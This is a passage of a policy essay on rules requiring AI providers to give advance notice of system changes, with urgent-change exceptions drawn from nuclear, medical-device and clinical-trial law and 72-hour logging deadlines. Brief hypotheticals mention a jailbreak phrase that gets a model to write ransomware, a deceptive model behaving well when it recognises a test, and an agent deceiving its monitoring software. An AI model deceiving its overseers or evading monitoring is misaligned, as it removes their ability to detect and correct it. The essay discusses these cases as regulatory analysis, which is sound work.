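where p is the chance that the change is harmful, q is the chance that notice reveals the harm in time, L is the loss avoided if it does, and c is the cost of each day's delay. The left side is the average loss that the wait prevents. The right side is what the wait costs.

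A company might want its chatbot to read files attached to customers' emails. A drafter can roughly estimate p from the FCA's *Implementing Technology Change*, a review by Britain's financial regulator of more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those the firms called major. This example therefore assumes that p is 4%, that a harmful version would cost users $2 million, and that each day of delay costs $1,000 in lost benefits. The value of q depends on the length of the wait, because customers find more problems when they have longer to look. The first few days probably help most, since automated tests find the obvious faults quickly. The values of q in this table are guesses that follow this pattern.

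| Days of notice | q | Average loss avoided | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | 10% | $8,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 14 | 25% | $20,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| 42 | 35% | $28,000 | $42,000 | −$14,000 |

Two weeks' notice does slightly better than three days', and six weeks is a mistake. If customers were only half as good at finding problems, two weeks would lose $4,000 and three days would still gain $1,000. The best notice period therefore depends heavily on q, which nobody seems to have measured for AI systems. A drafter can still raise q by requiring early access and test results, instead of just lengthening the wait.

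Suppose the same chatbot is telling some users to take dangerous doses of a common painkiller, and the company has a repair ready. Each day of delay leaves people exposed, so c might be $50,000. In the FCA's data, 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident. Using that figure for p and keeping q and L the same, three days' notice prevents an average loss of $3,000 and costs $150,000. The wait would break even only if a faulty repair could do $100 million of damage.

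This is why a rule needs an exception for urgent changes, and also why providers will be tempted to use the exception too often. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5% of the total in the FCA's sample, but some firms put almost 20% of their changes in that category. Some of those firms may have had older systems that broke more often, since the FCA found a link between old technology and emergency changes.

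The test has some weaknesses. The incident rates come from banks and similar firms, not AI companies, and they count operational failures, so they would probably not capture a change such as a chatbot becoming more flattering. The chance that an update breaks something for one customer may be far higher, as the 2024 study of prompts and API updates suggested, though each such loss is smaller. A provider that did the calculation itself would also probably choose a shorter wait than its users would, because it bears much of the losses from delay while they bear most of the harm from a bad update. The rule should therefore fix the period for each class of change and leave the provider only the classification.

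### Does waiting make changes any safer?

Many software engineers would object that waiting slows down improvements without preventing faults. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or closely with technology for *State of DevOps 2019*. It sorted them into four groups, from low to elite performers, by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the teams restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed.

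Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower failure rate. It did find that more approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier because more can go wrong at once. Respondents who understood clearly how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

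These results are weaker than they look. Two of the four performance measures concern speed, and approval takes time, so part of the 2.6 figure is almost true by definition. The result on failure rates matters more, but finding no evidence of a benefit in a survey doesn't show that there was none. The survey asked people about their organisations at a single point in time, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so some may have had approvals because they were already doing badly. Respondents also rated their own organisations, and DORA found them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so people who already favoured its methods were probably overrepresented.

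The FCA's review used firms' records of actual changes and had broadly similar findings. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The boards may still have helped, if engineers prepared changes more carefully because they knew a board would see them. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance did better, so the evidence doesn't favour abandoning formal controls.

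None of this research tested notice without approval. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, supports a kind of notice, since it describes change boards as good at telling people about changes. But it also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, which is a reason to doubt that a regulator would spot a bug by reading a notice. A customer, however, can run the new version on its own work and find failures that the provider would never have looked for.

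The finding about large, infrequent releases does apply to notice, because a provider that must wait six weeks has a reason to save up its changes even if nobody can refuse them. It has no such reason if it only has to log a change first and send a message at the same time. This favours short notice periods. As a starting point, a rule might set three business days for a prompt edit that changes what the system will do, ten for new weights or a lower default, and thirty only where customers will lose the old version altogether. DORA also advises making the ordinary process fast enough to use in an emergency, and a provider with a shorter normal wait will need the urgent exception less often.

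### Who receives the notice

FedRAMP notices always go to FedRAMP and to every agency that uses the service. The provider can add others, such as assessors or potential customers, but it doesn't have to tell the public. This suits a government purchasing programme. Notices under an AI rule have to reach more people, who can't all use the same information.

Business customers can do the most with advance notice, so they should get the longest period and the most detail. Without a rule, notice can work badly. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track changes their suppliers made, and they complained that suppliers often didn't tell them about changes. Yet changes caused 22% of the supplier incidents reported to the FCA in 2019.

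Many customers also have customers of their own. If a model provider gives a recruiting-tool vendor ten days' notice, and the vendor needs all ten to test its tool before passing the notice on, the retailer that uses the tool gets no notice. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, describes a similar delay in software repairs, where a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that build on its product haven't yet passed it on to users. A rule can reduce the delay by requiring the vendor to forward the provider's notice within a day, even if it hasn't finished testing.

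A regulator gains little from a few days' warning unless it can stop a change. It mainly needs complete records and the confidential details that other recipients don't get. To avoid sending it too many notices, a rule could let it search the log and require alerts only for changes that may weaken a safety case.

Outside evaluators are the most likely to find a problem that the provider never tested for, such as sycophancy. They need access to the new version and time to study it, and a few days is rarely enough. It makes sense to involve them only in larger changes, under agreements that let them see unpublished material.

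Most members of the public will never read a change log, and those who do can't usually delay a change to their chatbot. A short dated entry and a message in the product when the change takes effect are more useful to them than two weeks' warning on a web page. Publication still matters because a few careful readers are enough to find a problem, as happened with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

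### Keeping details back, and publishing them later

Some notices would help attackers. If a provider explains that its new filter blocks a particular phrasing that got the old version to help with a nerve agent, readers can try that phrasing on other companies' models. People who find flaws in ordinary software have long faced the same problem, and they usually handle it through coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, give it a deadline to fix the flaw, and publish the details later.

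Project Zero gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw. If they do so in time, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. Since July 2025 it has also published a notice within about a week of each report. The notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and says the aim is to warn companies that depend on the product. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the public list of these notices, was still growing in November 2026.

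Anthropic, whose models now find software flaws in large numbers, is replacing its 90-day disclosure deadline with shorter ones for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. Full technical details will generally follow 30 days after the patch.

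An AI rule can use the same two steps. When the provider changes the filter, it publishes an entry listing the system, the time of the change, the part that changed, a general reason such as "security", and the date the details will follow. The regulator gets the full notice at once. The details become public after, say, 45 days, unless the regulator agrees to an extension. In software, the deadline pushes the maker to repair the flaw. Here the provider has already repaired it, so the deadline instead stops the provider from keeping the details secret forever.

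The provider could still rewrite the hidden details before publishing them. Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, makes such changes detectable. For each flaw, Anthropic (2026) first publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full details. Anyone who later sees the details can repeat the calculation, and if even one letter has changed, the result won't match. A matching hash shows that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that the text was true. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was listed, so a regulator should rely on the date of publication.

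Flaws are also getting harder to keep secret. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw whose finder had arranged five days of secrecy so that Linux distributors could prepare a repair. Other people found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor was ready. Stanley (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the large open-source projects for which Stanley handles flaw reports are overwhelmed by the number they receive. A provider should therefore assume that others may soon discover whatever it is hiding, and should never treat secrecy as a substitute for a repair.

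Trade secrets need different treatment, because a patch doesn't make them safe to disclose. A training method may be worth protecting for years. The provider can usually describe what a change does without revealing how it works. For example, it can disclose that the updated model gives shorter answers and scores two points lower on a coding test, without describing the training data. The regulator can see the withheld details in confidence.

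A drafter should be careful about who decides what stays secret. Anthropic had practical reasons for hiding its limits on Fable 5, and a loose exception for security or trade secrets might have allowed this. The rule can let a provider withhold how a safeguard works, but it should always require the provider to disclose that the safeguard exists, what kinds of request it affects and what happens to those requests.

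## Deciding when an urgent change may go first

An urgent exception lets the provider make a repair first and disclose it afterwards when waiting would leave people exposed to a hazard that the provider already knows how to fix. The exception must be worded clearly enough that an engineer working overnight will be willing to use it, and narrowly enough that a product manager can't use it for an ordinary launch.

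### What happens without an exception

Suppose a provider learns at 17.00 on a Friday that a phrase circulating on a forum gets its model to write working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. People are using the phrase successfully 500 times an hour. Engineers could add a filter to block the phrase almost at once, but this would change what the system does, so the rule requires three business days' notice. The provider sends the notice immediately and switches the filter on at 17.00 on Wednesday. If the rate holds steady, the model will have written ransomware another 60,000 times by then. If the notice leaks, the total will be higher, because more people will know the phrase works.

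A faulty update can cause similar trouble. Suppose an update makes an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops pay some refunds twice. If the rule lets a provider return to a previously disclosed version as soon as it logs the change, most rollbacks need no exception. But if the payment company has since changed its software, the old version of the agent may not be able to connect to it. The provider would then have to combine the old weights with the new payment tool, a combination it has never disclosed. Switching refunds off would also be a modification, so a strict rule would require the provider to give notice before doing even that.

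Before the 1980s, American nuclear regulators had a rule this strict, and a plant operator could not depart from its licence under any circumstances. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that can inject water into the reactor, to keep nitrogen out of the core. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982), nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the plant's technical specifications prohibited the step. The commission concluded that absolute compliance could hinder efforts to protect the public, and that operators were understandably reluctant to break the terms of their licences.

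O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early version of the same argument for AI in *Deployment corrections*, a paper on how developers should respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They expect this to happen for several reasons. Testers can't cover every use of a general-purpose model, and some dangers appear only when it faces determined attackers or interacts with other software. A deceptive model might behave well when it recognises a test. Users may also find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to restrict a model quickly by blocking users, capping requests, removing features, prohibiting certain uses or shutting it down.

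In one invented case, a company changes a single setting to let customers send more prompts each hour. Agents that used to hit the limit a few minutes into every hour now run without stopping, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services.

The paper's method comes from cybersecurity and its cases are hypothetical, so it shows why speed could matter but not how often it will. OpenAI's late-night prompt patch of April 2025 is a later, real example, though a milder one. O'Brien and colleagues also list reasons why a company may hesitate to restrict its own product, including lost customers, legal risk and competitors who don't hesitate. A notice rule with no exception for urgent changes would add another reason. Later rules differ on such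 exceptions. FedRAMP lets a cloud provider make any significant change in an emergency, while the EU code of practice has no explicit exception.

### Five conditions

A sound exception requires an immediate hazard, meaning that serious harm appears likely before the ordinary notice period ends. If that period is three days, a fault that will probably injure someone tomorrow qualifies. The NRC set the same limit in 1982, when it said operators should not use its exception if they had time to get their licence amended.

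Harm to the provider's own income or reputation should not count as a reason for a change to go first. The nuclear rules deal with such problems separately. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes cases where a licence condition would force a plant to shut down with no benefit to safety. The operator can ask the commission not to enforce the condition for a while, but can't use the emergency exception to go ahead without asking.

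The provider must also have no adequate alternative that complies with the rule. In the ransomware example, it should consider whether suspending the abusive accounts would be enough, which might work against forty people but not against thousands. It should also consider restoring a disclosed version or using an emergency filter that it described to the regulator in advance. This condition encourages providers to prepare, because those with a good set of pre-authorised changes will seldom need the exception. An AI rule should follow the nuclear wording, under which an adequate alternative counts only if it is "immediately apparent", so that providers don't have to search for one while the hazard grows.

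The change should be the smallest that is sufficient. A provider that can stop the ransomware by blocking one phrase shouldn't block all programming help, and it shouldn't include a lower default effort setting in the same release without disclosing it. But a small change may not be enough. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around a company's filters faster than it can patch them. The company withdraws its model from everyone. It considers exempting approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. A reviewer should judge what was sufficient by what the provider knew at the time.

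A named person has to authorise the change, so that someone can explain it later. How senior that person should be depends on the change. O'Brien and colleagues describe Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop the line, and note that Amazon similarly lets customer service staff withdraw a product. An AI company could let any engineer on duty restrict a feature, but require a senior manager's approval for anything more complicated. Some responses have to be automatic because a person would be too slow, as when software stops a model from sending out the design of a new pathogen. The named person can approve the rule before it goes live because, as with routing, only an edit to the rule counts as a modification.

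The remaining condition is an expiry date, because emergency measures tend to stay in place after the emergency ends. In the raised prompt limit case, the company keeps its restriction for several months. A rule could give the provider 20 business days to either withdraw the change or complete the ordinary notice period for it. If new weights normally need ten days' notice, the provider must send the notice by the tenth day. The filter should not switch off automatically when the permission expires, since the attack may still be going on. A provider that misses the date has broken the rule but still has to keep its users safe.

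A clause with all five conditions might read: "A provider may make a change without prior notice if serious harm to people or their property appears likely before the notice period would end, and no adequate step that complies with this rule is immediately apparent. The change must go no further than the hazard requires, and a named officer must approve it first. This permission lapses after 20 business days, by which time the provider must have withdrawn the change or completed the ordinary notice period."

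### How nuclear and medical rules word it

None of the established exceptions contains all of these conditions. The table compares four of them.

| Provision | Hazard | Who decides | Permitted act | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Emergency in which the public needs immediate protection | A licensed senior operator, at minimum | Reasonable departure from the licence or technical specifications | Within one hour, for technical specifications |
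| EU medical devices, Article 87(8) | "Cases of urgency" | The manufacturer | Immediate corrective action on devices already on the market | Report still due, with no deadline specific to urgent action |
| US devices on the market, 21 CFR 814.39(d) | None; the change must make the device or its use safer | The manufacturer, once the FDA confirms that the filing qualifies | Listed changes to labels, quality controls and manufacturing | Full filing before the change |
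| US device trials, 21 CFR 812.35(a)(2) | Emergency threatening a participant's life or physical well-being | Not specified | Departure from the trial plan | Within 5 working days |

The nuclear exception is the closest model for AI. The commission adopted it in 1983, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* now applies nearly the same wording to newer reactors. The operator may take reasonable action that departs from its licence when the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. A senior operator must approve the action beforehand. Commissioner Gilinsky had argued for this requirement in 1982, saying that ordinary reactor operators weren't trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications. If someone higher in the chain of command is available, that person decides instead and doesn't need a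 senior operator's licence, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008).

The commission chose to leave its own staff out of the decision. It reasoned in 1982 that requiring their agreement would amount to amending the licence outside the normal procedure, and would shift responsibility for safety from the operator to the regulator. Staff on site might also be unqualified to judge. These reasons probably apply more strongly to AI, since few regulators know a provider's system as well as nuclear inspectors know a reactor.

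In return, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the operator to report any emergency departure from the technical specifications within an hour. While the event lasts, the operator must also immediately report worsening conditions, the effectiveness of its protective measures, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". That last requirement would suit AI well, because providers often have to respond to a fault before they know its cause. These provisions are worth checking for amendments before copying them, since the NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules in July.

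The wording for medical devices in Europe is much looser. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) normally requires a manufacturer to report a field safety corrective action before carrying it out. Such an action, for example a recall or a software repair, reduces the risk of serious harm from devices already on the market. The manufacturer can skip the advance report in "cases of urgency" when it needs to act immediately. Article 87 doesn't define urgency, specify who in the company decides, or limit the action to what the hazard requires. It sets deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on severity, but no separate deadline for urgent corrections. The default is still useful to a drafter because it already requires European manufacturers to give notice before most safety repairs.

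In the United States, the maker of a high-risk device normally needs the FDA's approval before any change that affects safety. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes a quicker route for some changes that make a device safer. The maker must still disclose the change first, by filing a full explanation and the date of the change, but once the FDA confirms that the filing qualifies, the maker can go ahead before the FDA approves the change itself. This route covers only a short list of changes, most of which add warnings, instructions or tests. If an AI program for reading brain scans starts to miss bleeds, the maker can use this route to warn doctors but not to repair the program.

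The evidence a company needs before acting also varies. The FDA (2008) moved to limit label changes made through this route to those based on newly acquired information, and to require sufficient evidence of a causal link for a stronger warning. That is sensible for a label, which doctors may read for years. Drug trials require less evidence. UCSF's *Protocol Amendments* explains that researchers can immediately make a change intended to remove an "apparent immediate hazard" to participants, then notify the FDA and the ethics board afterwards. An exception for AI systems should follow the drug-trial rule. Finding a cause can take time, as it did with the caching bug in Claude Code, and a provider facing a dangerous fault shouldn't have to prove its cause before limiting the damage.

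For device trials, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplemental applications* allows both emergency changes and small changes to the device or trial plan without approval, but treats them separately. Companies must report both kinds to the FDA within five working days. To make a small change, a company must have evidence that it meets a different set of criteria, and claiming an emergency isn't enough.

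### Allowing only restrictions and rollbacks

There is a good case for narrowing the exception further and allowing only changes that restrict the system or restore an earlier version. A system that does less usually has fewer new ways to fail, and an earlier version has a record that people can consult. Providers would have little reason to abuse the exception, since they rarely profit from making a product less useful. Reviewers could check compliance fairly easily by asking whether the system can now do anything it couldn't do before. The FDA's list works in a similar way, and almost everything O'Brien and colleagues recommend for emergencies takes something away from users.

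Urgent changes can do harm because people come to depend on these systems. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on either. They warn that shutting down a widely used model could lead to deaths in some industries. Even a narrow restriction can hurt people. If a provider reacts to a dangerous answer by blocking every question about overdoses, it also blocks questions from a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of pills.

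O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers agree on fallbacks in advance with customers whose work affects safety, and write them into contracts. A fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A disclosure rule can also require the provider to contact these customers when it imposes an urgent restriction, even if everyone else hears about it later. Sending a prepared message to a short list takes minutes, and a hospital that gets one can at least put more staff on the ward.

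A rule for urgent changes shouldn't treat every restriction as harmless. The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 were restrictions, and a provider could claim that similar limits addressed an urgent hazard. The provider should still have to show an immediate hazard and label the answers that the restriction affects.

A rollback can reintroduce an old flaw. Suppose version 7 of a medical chatbot reveals other patients' records in response to a certain phrase. Version 8 fixes that flaw but sometimes recommends dangerous doses. Going back to version 7 would stop the bad advice but expose the records again. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that a developer who isn't sure an earlier model would solve the problem may have to withdraw earlier models too.

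The best repair may be to restore version 7 behind a filter that blocks the phrase. An exception that allows only restricting version 8 or returning to an earlier version would, read strictly, forbid this combination. The rule should allow it if the provider records the old version's known flaws, explains why they are less dangerous than the current fault, and adds only what is necessary to contain them. If the provider can't contain the flaws, it may have to switch the chatbot off.

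Some urgent repairs expand what a system says or allows. A chatbot that quotes a fatal dose of a drug may need an added line giving the correct dose. A filter that blocks people in a mental health crisis may need loosening, and if it has blocked them since launch, there is no earlier version to restore. OpenAI's prompt patch in April 2025 added an instruction intended to counter flattery, which is hard to call a restriction. It can also be unclear whether a change makes a system more restrictive overall. Sending users to an older, weaker model reduces what they can do, but the older model may also be easier to trick.

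It therefore seems better to let the exception cover other urgent repairs too, but make it easiest to use for restrictions and rollbacks. An engineer on duty could approve restrictions and rollbacks under the ordinary conditions. For any other urgent repair, a senior manager would have to approve the change and write down why a restriction or rollback wouldn't be enough, and the permission would last ten business days instead of twenty. This makes the rule more complicated, but it avoids forbidding a repair merely because the repair adds something to the system.

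### How often American agencies skip notice

Critics of exceptions argue that they eventually become so common that the rule rarely applies. There are unusually good figures on this from American rulemaking. Federal agencies can skip the usual draft and public comments if they have good cause to find those steps "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that agencies gave no advance notice of about 35% of the major rules and 44% of the smaller ones they issued from 2003 to 2010. Agencies issued 568 major rules, which typically affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and about 30,000 smaller ones in that period. GAO based its estimates on a random sample of 1,338 rules from 52 agencies.

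Agencies claimed good cause for 77% of the major rules they issued without notice and 61% of the smaller ones, according to Nextgov's *Are citizens' voices heard in rulemaking?* (2013). Multiplying these figures by the shares of rules issued without notice shows that agencies used the good-cause exception for about 27% of major rules and about the same share of smaller ones. Most of the other rules issued without notice relied on exceptions in particular statutes.

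Officials told the GAO that they had skipped notice in some cases because a law required or authorised it, and in others because they had a deadline to meet. They described many of the smaller rules as mundane or procedural. The Hill's *Study* reports that the share of major rules without notice rose from 26% in 2008 to 40% in 2009, during the financial crisis. Some of the increase may therefore reflect real emergencies, but we can't tell how much from the percentages alone.

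An earlier GAO review, also titled *Federal Rulemaking*, found that agencies published about half of their 4,658 final regulatory actions in 1997 without advance notice. Most of these actions appeared to be administrative or technical, but agencies also published 11 of the 61 major rules (18%) this way, about half the share that the later review found.

A newer GAO review covers 20 January 2013 to 20 January 2025. It examined major interim final rules, which agencies issue without a prior proposal. Agencies cited good cause for about 71% of them, or roughly 82 of the 116 rules that Legis1 counts. Legis1 calls the 71% a decline from the earlier 77%, while the GAO calls the two figures consistent. The GAO's reading is safer because the reviews counted slightly different groups of rules. Both percentages leave out the rules that agencies did announce in advance, so they don't show how often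 agencies skipped notice, and it is unclear whether the practice has become more or less common since 2010.

An exception that covers about a quarter of cases hasn't replaced the rule, but it is far from rare. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though. The 27% overstates how often agencies claimed to be in a hurry, because the word "unnecessary" also lets them use the good-cause exception for trivial corrections. An AI rule can avoid this confusion by letting providers log trivial changes without notice and reserving the urgent exception for hazards. However, AI companies have a commercial reason to release things early, which most agencies lack. British financial firms may be a closer match, and the FCA found that some of them used the emergency label far more than most.

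Hoping that people will use an urgent exception sparingly isn't enough. The NRC expected its emergency exception to be used "rarely", and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* likewise says that researchers should rarely need to change a trial before the ethics board agrees. Neither expectation measures how often the exception is actually used.

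### Counts, ceilings and penalties

The simplest check is for every provider to publish, each quarter, how many changes it made under the urgent exception, how many it made after ordinary notice, and what kinds of hazard it was responding to. Customers and journalists could then question a provider that used the exception, say, five times as often as its competitors.

The exception rate should be the number of urgent changes divided by the number of changes that would normally have needed prior notice. Suppose a provider logs 300 changes in a quarter, of which 240 are minor and need only a log entry. The other 60 would normally need prior notice. The provider gives notice of 51 and makes nine under the exception, so its rate is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. Dividing by all 300 changes would give 3% and make the exception look rarely used.

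If the rule sets a ceiling of 10%, this provider has exceeded it, and the regulator reviews all nine changes. It might find that five of them blocked attacks in progress, two corrected dangerous medical advice, and two added features the company wanted ready for a conference. Using the exception for the two features was an abuse. The other seven changes were justified, but they alone would have put the rate at 11.7%, which is still over the ceiling.

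So a ceiling should only trigger a review. If it were a hard limit, a provider that had used up its allowance would have to leave the next attack running. Chance alone will also push some careful providers over the ceiling. If each of the 60 changes had an independent 8% chance of being urgent, the rate would exceed 10% in about one quarter out of five. Over a full year, with 240 changes, the chance of exceeding 10% would fall to about one in ten. In practice the rate will vary more than this, because one attack can require several urgent repairs. A 12-month rate is therefore better than a quarterly one, and a small provider shouldn't face a review just because one of its three changes was urgent.

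There is no evidence yet on the right ceiling for AI, and 10% is only a starting point. It falls between the 3 to 5% of changes that were emergencies across the FCA's sample and the almost 20% at some firms. Providers could also lower their emergency rate by sending notices of trivial changes, which would add to the total. Publishing the raw counts makes this easier to spot.

Reviewers should also ask whether the provider caused the urgency. When nuclear operators request temporary relief from a licence condition, the NRC (1999) holds a valid request against them only if they caused the need through poor planning or by failing to fix a problem earlier. The same test would suit an AI provider that knew about a bypass for three weeks and repaired it only when attackers began to use it. The provider should still make the repair at once, but it should have to explain why it didn't give notice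 during those three weeks, and any penalty should be for the delay.

An engineer who fears a fine may leave a dangerous system running, so penalties need some care. The NRC said in 1982 that it would review each use of its exception and might require a written explanation, but would penalise an operator only if the action was unreasonable in all the circumstances of the emergency. An AI regulator could treat honest mistakes the same way and save heavy fines for providers that invent a hazard or conceal what they changed. For repeated misuse, it could require a second manager's signature on every urgent change, or longer notice for the provider's ordinary releases. It shouldn't remove the exception completely, because that would harm the people at risk from the next fault.

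A little paperwork can also discourage casual use of the exception. At Wisconsin, researchers who change a trial to remove an immediate hazard must report it twice, as a change to the trial and as an unanticipated problem, and explain why they couldn't wait for the board. A rule could similarly require an AI provider to file every urgent change as an incident. A product manager who wanted to skip the ten days' notice for a new feature would have to sign a statement, which customers could read, that the company had a safety emergency.

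## Logging an urgent change within seventy-two hours

A provider that uses the urgent exception must still log the change afterward. Many laws on data breaches, cyberattacks and AI set a seventy-two-hour deadline. Nearly all of them apply it to incidents, in which something went wrong, whereas this log records a change that someone chose to make.

### Where the figure comes from

The best-known 72-hour limit is in Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. If it takes longer, it must give reasons. The limit may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to seek a 96-hour deadline for only those breaches likely to put people at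 high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). They can't negotiate with the European Parliament until it settles its position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes.

Article 23 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy and health, requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that.

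In the United States, defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would extend the same limit to about 316,000 organisations, as estimated in Infosecurity Magazine's *US*. This requirement is not yet in force because it depends on a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 11 November. The duties are expected to begin in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

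New York then brought the 72-hour limit into AI law. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* likened the limit in the RAISE bill to the one for cybersecurity breaches. Governor Hochul wanted California's 15 days instead, and only for incidents that had definitely happened. Legislative leaders got 72 hours, starting from a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois also chose 72 hours. Because New York's figure came from a negotiation, it is weak evidence that 72 hours is the right length for anything else.

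The EU code of practice sets different deadlines for different harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. The table compares these rules. The effective date for Illinois comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

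| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible | In force |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Awareness of the incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | In force |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Awaiting final rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | From 1 January 2027 |
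| Illinois SB 315 | Reasonable belief | As in New York | From 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| EU code of practice | Awareness | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary |

### Why an incident report can't replace a log

The American AI laws require reports only of very serious events. In the text from the New York State Senate, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things: (1) someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and a person is hurt or killed; (2) a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm; (3) a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed; or (4) a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California and Illinois use the same definition.

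GPT-4o's flattery and the faults in Claude Code would be hard to fit under any of these headings. A provider that repairs a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt may also have no incident to report, so an incident rule alone would leave no public or official record of the most successful urgent changes.

The reports also contain little about repairs. The Illinois act requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it, according to the Illinois General Assembly. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But a list of corrective actions need not include the exact text of a new system prompt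 or the minute users first got it.

This reflects a difference in purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers incidents involving high-risk systems, describes reporting as an early warning system and a way to hold companies responsible. Regulators read incident reports to learn who is in danger. Reviewers read change logs to check whether the provider was entitled to skip notice, and customers read them to learn why their applications behave differently. Incident reports would not help customers, since all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

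One event can require both an incident report and a log entry. Suppose a company discovers on Monday that its AI agent has been deceiving the software that monitors it, seriously enough to count as an incident, and removes two of the agent's tools on Tuesday. In New York, the incident report would be due on Thursday. Under a 72-hour limit, the log entry would be due on Friday, because the change came a day after the discovery. The company could use one form for both if the form has separate spaces for the discovery and the repair.

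### Acting first and filing afterwards

Britain's rules for clinical trials are a better guide, because they cover deliberate changes made before anyone has approved them. Regulation 30 of *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* allows the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) or the investigator (who runs it at a particular site) to take "appropriate urgent safety measures" to protect participants from an immediate hazard. The original 2004 text required the sponsor to notify the medicines regulator and the ethics committee in writing immediately, and no later than three days from the date of the measures. The notice had to describe the measures and the circumstances that led to them.

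In practice the sponsor reported twice, first by phone and then in writing. Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Urgent Safety Measures*, which describes the three-day rule, tells sponsors to phone the regulator, the MHRA, within 24 hours and discuss the event with a medical assessor. The written notice was a substantial amendment, the usual application for an important change to a trial, and had to justify the measures. An investigator who had acted alone had to tell the sponsor immediately so that the sponsor could meet the deadline.

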